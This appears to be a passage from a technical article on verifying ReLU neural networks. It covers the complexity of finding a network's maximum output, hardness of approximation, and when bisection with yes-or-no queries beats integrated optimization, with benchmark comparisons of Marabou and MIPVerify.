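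The second half of the proof translates any 3-SAT formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the clause "A or B or C" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This equals 1 if at least one of the inputs is 1 and 0 if all are 0. A negated variable enters as 1 − a. The output is the sum of the clause values, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them.

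This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network also accepts values in between. Katz and colleagues therefore computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input x, with a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x from 0 to 1 passes this test, not only those near 0 or 1 as Katz and colleagues believed. If every input is 1/2, the three terms of each clause add up to 3/2, so each clause outputs 1 and the query returns yes for every formula, satisfiable or not. According to Sälzer and Lange, a later version of the *Reluplex* article repaired this half of the proof but not the other.

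Their own repair leads to a very simple hard network, with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables, it computes

g(x) = Σ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's three terms)

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. It is at most 1/2 and reaches 1/2 only at 0 and 1, and the clauses can only subtract. So g never exceeds n/2 on the box of inputs between 0 and 1, and it equals n/2 exactly at the choices that satisfy the formula. Answering Q(n/2) therefore solves 3-SAT.

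With two variables and the shorter clauses "A or B" and "not A or not B", the network is

g = |a − 1/2| + |b − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

At a = 1 and b = 0 the formula holds and g = 1, which is n/2. At a = b = 1 the second clause fails and g = 0.

For deeper networks, Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains hard even when every weight and bias must be one of three fixed values: zero, a negative number or a positive number.

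Since Q(d) is NP-complete, its complement "g never reaches d" is coNP-complete. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe, some true properties of networks have no short proof in any format. In that case, the exponential proof trees described earlier are not due only to Marabou's proof format.

### Decision, value and search

Deciding whether p* equals v requires checking that some input reaches v, which is a question in NP, and that no input exceeds v, which is a question in coNP. In the networks of Sälzer and Lange, no input exceeds n/2, so for v = n/2 only the first condition needs to be checked, whereas in general both do.

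Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, set out how the versions of an optimization problem relate. Their subject is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. In the running example it is 2, the steepest slope of f. They list three versions in order of decreasing difficulty, shown here for the maximum of f:

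| Version | Task | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | find a best input | x = 3 |
| Value (Jordan and Dimakis call it "computational") | find the optimal value | p* = 2 |
| Decision | decide whether the optimal value is at least k | answer Q(k) |

An efficient algorithm for one version also solves the versions below it. In the other direction, Jordan and Dimakis note that binary search can find the value by solving a series of decision problems. The search finds p* exactly, not just to within a tolerance, because p* is a fraction with a bounded denominator. The number of digits in that bound grows polynomially with the length of the network's description, and so does the number of queries. The method therefore runs in polynomial time with an NP *oracle*, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question in NP in one step.

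Once we know p*, we can also find a best input with one query per ReLU. For each ReLU in turn, we ask whether some input reaches p* with this ReLU active and the earlier ones in their recorded states. We record the ReLU as active if the answer is yes and inactive if it is no. An extra output that copies the number entering the ReLU lets us express its state as an ordinary output condition. Solving one linear program then gives the input. In the running example, all three answers are yes. The last ReLU counts as active because the number entering it at x = 3 is exactly zero. This leaves the piece 3 ≤ x ≤ 4, whose maximum is at x = 3.

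Therefore, either threshold queries, computing p*, and finding a best input can all be solved in polynomial time, or none of them can.

### Why equivalence does not predict running times

A polynomial factor can be large. For example, exact bisection could need thousands of queries. The equivalence also compares the hardest cases over all networks, but someone with a particular network wants to know how long the two tasks take on that network.

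The difficulty of deciding Q(d) can depend strongly on the threshold d. In the network of Sälzer and Lange, the triangle relaxation lets each |xᵢ − 1/2| take the value 1/2 at every xᵢ. With all inputs at 1/2, the clauses subtract nothing, so the root bound is n/2 for every formula. A single linear program therefore refutes Q(d) for any d above n/2. At d = n/2, Q(d) encodes an arbitrary 3-SAT instance, and the relaxation gives no information about whether it is satisfiable.

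Networks trained on data can be much easier to verify than these constructions. For example, the solver rarely had to branch on the digit classifier of Tjeng and colleagues. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which requires only that some networks be hard.

### Approximating the maximum

An engineer might accept an estimate of p* with a guaranteed error bound. To show that even such an estimate is hard to compute, complexity theorists use *gap problems*, in which the optimum is known to be either above one threshold or below a lower one, and the task is to determine which.

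The network of Sälzer and Lange already has a gap between satisfiable formulas, for which p* is n/2, and unsatisfiable ones, for which p* is at most n/2 − 1. To prove the second bound, suppose the formula is unsatisfiable and each clause has three different variables. Round each entry of any input x to the nearer of 0 and 1. Some clause fails at the rounded input. Let s be the total distance by which rounding moved that clause's three variables. At x, the absolute values add up to at most n/2 − s, and the clause subtracts at least 1 − s, so g(x) is at most n/2 − 1. An algorithm that always estimated p* with an error below 1/2 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

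Jordan and Dimakis define the gap as a ratio. In a c-gap problem, the optimum is either at least k or below k/c. An algorithm that always finds a solution whose value is at least 1/c of the optimum would solve this problem, because it would return at least k/c in the first case and less than k/c in the second. If the gap problem is hard, approximating the optimum within a factor of c is hard too.

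Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a network's maximum output within any fixed ratio. Applying one more ReLU to the network above gives ReLU(g − n/2 + 1), whose maximum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. An estimate within any fixed ratio would distinguish these two cases. Ratios are a poor measure here because adding a constant to the output changes them. A fixed additive error is also a poor measure, because multiplying the output by 1,000 multiplies the gap between the two cases by 1,000. The error has to be measured relative to the range of the outputs.

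Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind for networks with a single input and only three units in each hidden layer, but many layers. The input is a number between 0 and 1 that stores a whole choice of truth values in its base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The network reads the digits one by one, checks the clauses in turn, and outputs the number of clauses that fail. For the clauses "A or not B" and "not A or B", the valid inputs are:

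| A | B | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 5/16 | 0 |
| true | false | 7/16 | 1 |
| false | true | 13/16 | 1 |
| false | false | 15/16 | 0 |

Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment satisfies at most slightly more than 7/8 of the clauses. For these formulas, the network's smallest output over the valid inputs is therefore either 0 or at least (1/8 − η)m, where m is the number of clauses and η is any small positive constant. Bournez and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm estimates this minimum to within (1/16 − η)m. The same holds for the maximum of the negated output.

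An error of m/16 is about 6% of the range from 0 to m, but always answering m/16, without looking at the network, is never off by more than that. This is because a random choice fails each clause with probability 1/8, so some choice fails at most m/8 clauses, and the smallest output always lies between 0 and m/8. For these networks, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a noticeably smaller error.

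The result with three units covers only the valid inputs, but verification usually concerns every input in an interval. To extend the result, Bournez and colleagues add a test for valid inputs. In each round, the idealized test multiplies the input by 4 and removes the leading digit if it is 1 or 3. Otherwise, it returns 1 in that round and all later ones. After n rounds, the result is 0 only for the valid inputs. For example, 7/16 becomes 3/4 and then 0, but 0.6 becomes 1 and stays there. A ReLU network cannot reproduce the jumps in this test, so the actual test also accepts some invalid inputs, all very close to shorter encodings. Another part of the network converts these to valid inputs. A fourth unit in each layer carries the test result to the end, where the network adds a multiple of it to the output. The gap then holds on the whole interval from 0 to 1. The paper is a preprint dated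 6 October 2026, so few people can have checked its proofs.

### Approximating slopes and distances

An approximation ratio makes sense for the Lipschitz constant because adding a constant to the network's output does not change it. Jordan and Dimakis prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, that 3-SAT cannot be solved in subexponential time.

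The proof starts from the problem of finding a graph's largest *independent set*, a set of vertices with no two joined by an edge. The network has one input and one ReLU per vertex. Each ReLU is active only if the vertex's input is close to 1 or above and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1 or below, so the ReLUs of two neighbours can never be active together. Each active ReLU adds 1 to the size of the slope, measured as the sum of the absolute slopes in all input directions. The largest slope therefore equals the size of the largest independent set, which is known to be extremely hard to approximate.

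Jordan and Dimakis mention only one earlier result of this type. Weng, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2018 that it is hard to approximate a network's robustness when the attacker's budget limits the sum of all changes to the input.

The network of Sälzer and Lange can be extended to show why the robustness radius is hard to approximate when the input region is bounded. Suppose it has an additional input t that can become very large, and an input is undesired if g + t/K ≥ n/2 for some large constant K. The reference input has t = 0 and every other entry equal to 1/2. If the 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, changing each of the other entries by 1/2 is enough to reach an undesired input. Otherwise, g falls short of n/2 by at least 1, so t must be at least K. Since K = 2^100 takes only about 100 binary digits to write down, the two possible radii can differ by a huge factor. An algorithm that estimated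 the radius even to within a factor of a billion would solve 3-SAT. This holds whether distance is the sum of the changes or the largest change.

Another relaxation allows small changes to the network's weights. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, study networks with inputs of 0 or 1 and a yes-or-no output. Deciding whether such a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Their randomized test accepts every network that always outputs 0. With probability at least 2/3, it rejects networks that would still be far from always outputting 0 after any small change to their weights. The number of weights it reads does not depend on the size of the network. But a network that outputs 1 on a few inputs may pass, so passing does not prove that no counterexample exists.

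### When exact optimization is polynomial

The hard networks above need both many ReLUs and either many inputs or many layers. Limiting these quantities can make the problem easy:

| Restriction | Finding p* exactly |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of ReLUs | polynomial |
| One input, one unit per layer | polynomial |
| Fixed number of inputs and of layers | polynomial |
| One hidden layer, any number of inputs | NP-hard |
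| One input, four units per layer, any number of layers | NP-hard |

Since k ReLUs allow at most 2^k combinations of states, Sälzer and Lange conclude that reachability is polynomial when k is fixed.

Bournez and colleagues show that if each layer has a single unit, the output is monotone in the input, so its maximum over an interval is at an endpoint. They leave open the case of two or three units per layer when the input can be any number between 0 and 1.

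If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the number of linear pieces is polynomial in the number of ReLUs, and solving one linear program per piece finds p*. With one input, each ReLU in the first hidden layer adds at most one breakpoint, which is why the three ReLUs of the running example give four pieces. With two inputs, N ReLUs in that layer draw N lines, which cut the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 parts. For any fixed number of inputs, a power of N bounds the number of parts, and each further layer cuts every part again in the same way. The exponent grows with the number of inputs, so the polynomial bound has no practical value for an image with hundreds of pixels.

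The number of layers must be fixed as well. In the network of Bournez and colleagues, the test for valid inputs has one input and two units per layer, but after n rounds it returns to zero at 2ⁿ separate points, so its number of pieces grows exponentially with depth.

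## When each formulation is cheaper to solve

Worst-case theory ignores polynomial factors, so it treats one run of an optimizer and a few dozen threshold queries as equally hard. On a particular network, the difference in running time can determine whether an answer arrives within an hour or not at all. That difference depends on the time per query, which depends mainly on how close the threshold is to p*.

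### A cost model

An optimizer takes time T for its single run, while bisection takes the total time of its queries. Starting from an interval of width 10, bisection needs 17 queries to reach a tolerance of 0.0001, because 10/0.0001 = 100,000 lies between 2^16 and 2^17. The threshold in query i is at most 10/2^i from p*. This bound is 5 for the first query, about 0.01 for the tenth and less than 0.0001 for the last.

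Suppose that h of the 17 queries are hard and take T/s each, where s is the decision solver's speed advantage, and that each easy query takes 1% of T. Bisection is faster than optimization if

h/s + (17 − h)/100 < 1

| Hard queries | Share of the 17 | Speed advantage s that bisection needs |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 17 |
| 9 | 53% | 9.8 |
| 4 | 24% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 6% | 1.2 |

The hard queries are mostly refutations near p*, and their number depends on where p* lies in the starting interval. If p* is just below the upper end, almost every answer is yes, and the solver can stop at the first witness. If p* is just above the lower end, almost every answer is no. This is the worst case for bisection, and it occurs when the user starts with a nearly optimal input and a loose certified bound. If p* is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, half the answers are no on average.

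With the same bounds and splits, refuting a threshold never takes more nodes than finding p* exactly. When the threshold is near p*, however, it can take almost as many, so s is close to 1. A larger advantage has to come from something else, such as a faster program or an output constraint that tightens the relaxation.

### Nodes against distance in the running example

With the triangle relaxation, the running example needs at most three nodes for any refutation, however close the threshold is to p*. Weaker bounds show the effect of distance better. Let the search use interval arithmetic and halve the input interval at each split. On a part [a, b], the upper bound on f is then

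b − 2·ReLU(a−1) + 3·ReLU(b−2) − 3·ReLU(a−3)

On all of X this bound is 10, and f(0) = 0, so bisection starts with an interval of width 10, as in the cost model. On a part [3, 3+w] just to the right of the peak, the bound is 2 + 4w. To refute the threshold 2 + δ, the search has to keep halving this part until 4w is below δ. Each time δ halves, the search goes one level deeper and visits about ten more nodes.

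| Query | Q(5) | Q(3) | Q(2.1) | Q(2.01) | Q(2.001) | Q(2.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 7 | 17 | 45 | 77 | 107 | 145 |

Of the 17 bisection queries, nine return no and eight return yes. Each yes takes three nodes if the search evaluates f at the midpoint of every part, because x = 3 is the midpoint of [2, 4]. The whole bisection takes 759 nodes, 666 of them in the six refutations closest to p*. An optimizer with a tolerance of 0.0001 takes 145 nodes, so bisection would need to process nodes more than about 5.2 times as fast to finish sooner. This ratio is far below 17 because the yes answers and the early refutations need few nodes.

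The number of queries is a poor guide to the total work. Suppose bisection raises its lower end to the witness's value, as it can after any yes. The third query returns x = 3, the lower end rises to 2, and all 13 remaining thresholds lie above p*. The search now takes 16 queries instead of 17 but 1,270 nodes instead of 759, because slow refutations replace quick yes answers. Once x = 3 is known, the single query Q(2.0001) would have been enough. That takes 148 nodes, including the three used to find x = 3, which is almost the same as the optimizer.

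How much more work bisection takes than the optimizer also depends on how steeply the work of a refutation grows near p*. If f has a second input that does not affect its value, the maximum lies along a line instead of at one point, and the number of undecided parts along that line doubles at every level. If the work of a refutation is proportional to 1/δ, the same 17 queries take about 3.2 times the work of the optimizer, and the last two refutations account for 94% of the queries' work.

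Bisection can also happen to test a threshold very close to p*. If p* is 4.9999999 and the first threshold is 5, the first refutation is harder than any that the tolerance requires. An optimizer never has to resolve differences smaller than its tolerance.

Parallel hardware doesn't remove the penalty. If a graphics processor bounds all parts on one level of the tree at once, the running time depends on the number of levels. In the one-input example, bisection goes through 128 levels in total and the optimizer through 19, a ratio of 6.7 instead of 5.2. Late refutations become almost as quick as early ones, so the early ones make up a larger share of the total time.

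### Distance and time on trained networks

Running times also grew as the threshold came closer to p* when Bunel and colleagues varied the margin of a property.

Li and colleagues report figures in their E-Globe paper that show how large the margin must be for a quick answer. For ten images of handwritten digits, they measured how far the certified bound at the root was from the true optimum. Their table also includes CROWN, which propagates linear bounds through the network once without adjusting any slopes. When the problem is restated as a maximization, the property fails if the violation reaches 0, so p* is |p*| away from the threshold.

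| Method | Largest pixel change | Average error of the root bound | Average error divided by \|p*\| | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.069 | 0.0014 s |
| α-CROWN | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.068 | 0.096 s |
| CROWN | 0.1 | 42.7 | 5.75 | 0.0022 s |
| α-CROWN | 0.1 | 35.5 | 5.02 | 0.11 s |

A root bound proves a true property exactly when its error is smaller than |p*|. At the smaller pixel change, CROWN's ten ratios of error to |p*| average 0.069, so they sum to 0.69 and none can reach 1. A single pass of about a millisecond was therefore enough to prove the property wherever it held. E-Globe took 0.38 seconds on average just to find a nearly optimal input, so for these images deciding the property is hundreds of times faster than computing the optimum.

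At the larger pixel change, the average error is five times the distance or more, so the root bound will often fail to settle whether the property holds. Both formulations then need branch and bound. A MILP solver took 161 seconds on average to find the optimum for these ten images.

Tolerance affects an optimizer much as distance affects a decision. Li and colleagues varied E-Globe's tolerance from 0.01 to 1 on one hard image, and its lead over the MILP solver grew rapidly as the tolerance loosened. An engineer who needs only the first digit of a value should therefore set a loose tolerance rather than compute four digits.

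Training can increase the distance. In their tutorial on controllers, Li and colleagues describe training a controller directly on the verifier's certified bounds so that the bounds move past the threshold. In a task with a two-dimensional quadrotor model, the verifier checked the resulting network five times as fast as one trained only on counterexamples.

### Three solvers on the same 785 problems

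Strong and colleagues made the main direct comparison of bisection and optimization in the journal version of their paper, published online in October 2021. They compared MarabouOpt, their integrated optimizer, with the bisection program MarabouBin and with MIPVerify, which uses a MILP solver. Each run was limited to one processor, 8 GB of memory and two hours.

The problems came in four sets:

- **ACAS Xu, output.** Each of 45 networks advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions, using 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. The programs maximized the difference between two outputs over four input regions per network, which gives 180 problems.
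- **ACAS Xu, perturbation.** For the same networks, the programs looked for the smallest change to one input that produces an undesired output. With five inputs per network, this gives 225 problems.
- **TinyTaxiNet.** Three networks with 32, 64 and 128 ReLUs estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from an image of 16 by 8 pixels. The programs maximized the estimated distance from the centre line in 180 problems.
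- **MNIST.** Four networks with 100 to 800 ReLUs classify handwritten digits. The programs looked for the smallest change to an image, up to 0.05 per pixel, that leads to a chosen wrong label, in 200 problems.

The table shows the number of problems solved and, in brackets, the average time per solved problem, computed from the published totals.

| Problem set | MarabouOpt (integrated) | MarabouBin (bisection) | MIPVerify (MILP) |
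|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, perturbation (225) | 174 (1,301 s) | 123 (4,103 s) | 138 (2,178 s) |
| ACAS Xu, output (180) | 97 (638 s) | 82 (1,310 s) | 90 (13 s) |
| TinyTaxiNet (180) | 126 (49 s) | 120 (169 s) | 180 (17.5 s) |
| MNIST (200) | 14 (944 s) | 29 (1,838 s) | 61 (1,625 s) |
| All (785) | 411 | 354 | 469 |

Each program's average time leaves out the problems on which it timed out, so the averages cover different problems. For example, MIPVerify's average of 13 seconds on the ACAS Xu output problems means that it either finished quickly or timed out.

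The two Marabou programs give the cleanest comparison of the formulations because they share most of their code. Integration helped on three of the four sets. From the published overlaps, MarabouOpt solved 82 problems that MarabouBin did not, and MarabouBin solved 25 that MarabouOpt did not. On the problems they solved, bisection took between 1.9 and 3.5 times as long on average, much less than the factor of 17 in the running example's node counts, though timeouts lower these ratios by excluding the slowest bisections.

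Preprocessing explains part of the penalty. Before searching, Marabou tightens the bounds on every unit by solving many small problems. MarabouOpt took about 900 seconds on each of a group of ACAS Xu perturbation problems, and Strong and colleagues explain that it finished many of them quickly after preprocessing. A program that calls an unmodified verifier repeats this pass in every query. Strong and colleagues gave MarabouBin 0.5 seconds for each small problem instead of 1, because that worked best in a separate search over settings. If a pass then took 450 seconds, 16 queries would still use up the two hours before any branching.

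### Why bisection did better on MNIST

On MNIST, MarabouBin solved 29 problems and MarabouOpt solved 14. Strong and colleagues call this surprising and say it merits further investigation. They offer no explanation, but their design choices suggest some possible ones.

The starting interval was short. The radius lies between 0 and 0.05, so reaching a tolerance of 0.0001 takes only nine queries.

MarabouBin also starts in the middle, at a radius of 0.025, without first checking whether the full region contains a misclassified image. Strong and colleagues chose this starting point because they expected queries over the full region to be slow and many problems to have a solution. If the first query finds a misclassified image, the search never covers the outer half of the region. MarabouOpt has to bound the units over the full region from the start. Halving the radius halves the intervals of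 all 784 pixels, and relaxations are tighter on smaller regions.

This could also explain why starting in the middle helped less on the ACAS Xu perturbation problems, where bisection clearly did worse. The radius there applied to only one of the five inputs, and the other four apparently kept their full ranges, so halving the radius shrinks the region in only one direction.

This account is only plausible, because the experiment didn't vary the starting point, the preprocessing limit and the formulation separately. The sample is also small. Each program solved less than a third of the MNIST problems, and MIPVerify solved more than twice as many as MarabouBin.

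### The choice of program and the choice of formulation

On TinyTaxiNet, replacing bisection with an integrated search solved six more problems, and replacing Marabou with a MILP solver solved another 54. If each timeout counts as two hours, MarabouOpt took at least 2,194 seconds per problem on average, about 125 times as long as MIPVerify. That difference is far larger than any slowdown the cost model predicts for bisection, so bisection with the faster program could have beaten an integrated search with the slower one.

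No program was best on every problem. MIPVerify solved 86 problems that neither of the others did, MarabouOpt solved 36 and MarabouBin 3, all of them perturbation problems. Together, MIPVerify and MarabouOpt solved 519 of the 522 problems that at least one program solved. Running these two in parallel with the same time limit would have been a better use of a second processor than adding bisection.

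The comparison is also dated, because all runs used a single processor and Marabou later gained a tighter bounding method. The verifiers of 2025 and 2026 run on graphics processors, but their published tests mostly measure one formulation at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 problems, all of them yes-or-no questions. E-Globe's speedups are measured against a MILP solver, so they combine the effects of a new algorithm, a looser tolerance and different hardware. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues explains how to verify, bound and optimize with the same program but does not compare the running times of the three modes. A simple experiment would be to bisect with `verify` and run `maximize` on the same problems, which would separate the effect of the formulation from that of the program.

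### What users ask for

Tool developers mostly face pressure to produce yes-or-no answers. As early as 2019, Bunel and colleagues measured solvers by the time they took to prove or disprove a property. VNN-COMP, an annual competition with its seventh edition scheduled for July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), does so too. It gives no points for bounds, so a tool that proves only that a violation never exceeds 0.001 scores zero.

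Yes-or-no answers are also easier to check, because checking an optimal value would require both a good input and a certified bound in every instance. Even so, the evidence for yes-or-no answers is incomplete. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists 437 results of one tool, SobolBox, as incorrect or missing a counterexample, and names mandatory proofs for "no" answers as a longer-term goal.

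Some applications need more than a yes or no. In *model predictive control*, a controller uses a model of a system, which can be a neural network, to predict the results of possible actions, and picks the sequence with the lowest predicted objective value. In an example by Li and colleagues, the action is a number between −5 and 5 and the network predicts the next state as two numbers. The controller needs the action that minimizes the first number plus half the second while keeping the first below 2. A threshold query would return some action whose objective value is below a given amount, but that action might be far from the best. Gradient descent finds an action quickly but can stop at a local minimum, and the certified bounds show how much better another action could be.

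Another case is proving that a controlled system settles at a resting state. Engineers do this by finding a *Lyapunov function* V, an energy-like function that is zero at rest, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. Li and colleagues check a condition on a box of states. At every state in the box, either V falls by a fixed fraction and the next state is still in the box, or V is at least ρ. If the condition holds, the system settles from every state in the box with V below ρ. The verifier returns yes or no for a given ρ, but the engineer wants the largest ρ for which the condition holds, because it guarantees stability over the largest region.

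Suppose a system has one state variable x in [−4, 4], and its next state is 0.5x + 1.5·ReLU(x − 1). The goal is to find the largest ρ such that V = |x| falls by at least 10% at each step from every state with V ≤ ρ. For x above 1, the next state is 2x − 1.5, which is at most 0.9x only up to x = 15/11, so the largest certifiable ρ is about 1.364. A successful check with ρ = 1 would miss more than a quarter of this region. A condition that holds for one ρ holds for every smaller ρ, so bisection works, and nine queries narrow the interval from [0, 4] to a width of less than 0.01. An optimizer could instead minimize V over the states where the decrease condition fails, which is the same kind of problem as finding a robustness radius. The guarantee is still conservative, since the system settles to 0 from every positive x below 1.5.

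For image classifiers, the optimal value can differ between images that get the same answer at a single threshold. On one of their MNIST networks, Strong and colleagues found that a change of 0.001 per pixel was enough to produce a wrong label for one image, while another needed 0.048. A query at a radius of 0.05 gives the same answer for both.

Approximate values without a guarantee take very little time to compute. On the output problems, Strong and colleagues also ran three local optimizers, whose median times were between 0.13 and 0.35 seconds. The slowest of them, L-BFGS, usually came closest to the true optimum, but on some problems the local optimizers were far from it.

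### Choosing a formulation

**A single query** works best when the requirement fixes the threshold, especially when p* is further from the threshold than the root bound's error. For the ten digit images with small pixel changes, CROWN proved every true property this way in about a millisecond. A single query can also confirm a value that a local optimizer has found, as in Sherlock's last step. In the running example, confirming the value took 148 nodes, while bisection took 759.

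Bisection makes sense when the available decision solver is much faster than the optimizer. With 17 queries, nine of them hard, the decision solver has to be about ten times as fast. The TinyTaxiNet results show that speed differences between programs can be larger than that. Bisection is also more promising when the starting interval is only a few hundred times the tolerance and each yes answer shrinks the region in every direction. The MNIST problems had both features and were the only set on which MarabouBin solved more problems than MarabouOpt.

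Integrated optimization is the better default when the same program offers both formulations, because it avoids repeating refutations and preprocessing. MarabouOpt solved 57 more problems than MarabouBin overall. Integrated optimization also suits a controller with a fixed time limit, since an optimizer can return its best action so far and a certified bound when time runs out. For networks with no more than about a hundred ReLUs, a MILP solver appears to be the better choice, as one solved all 180 TinyTaxiNet problems in 17.5 seconds on average.
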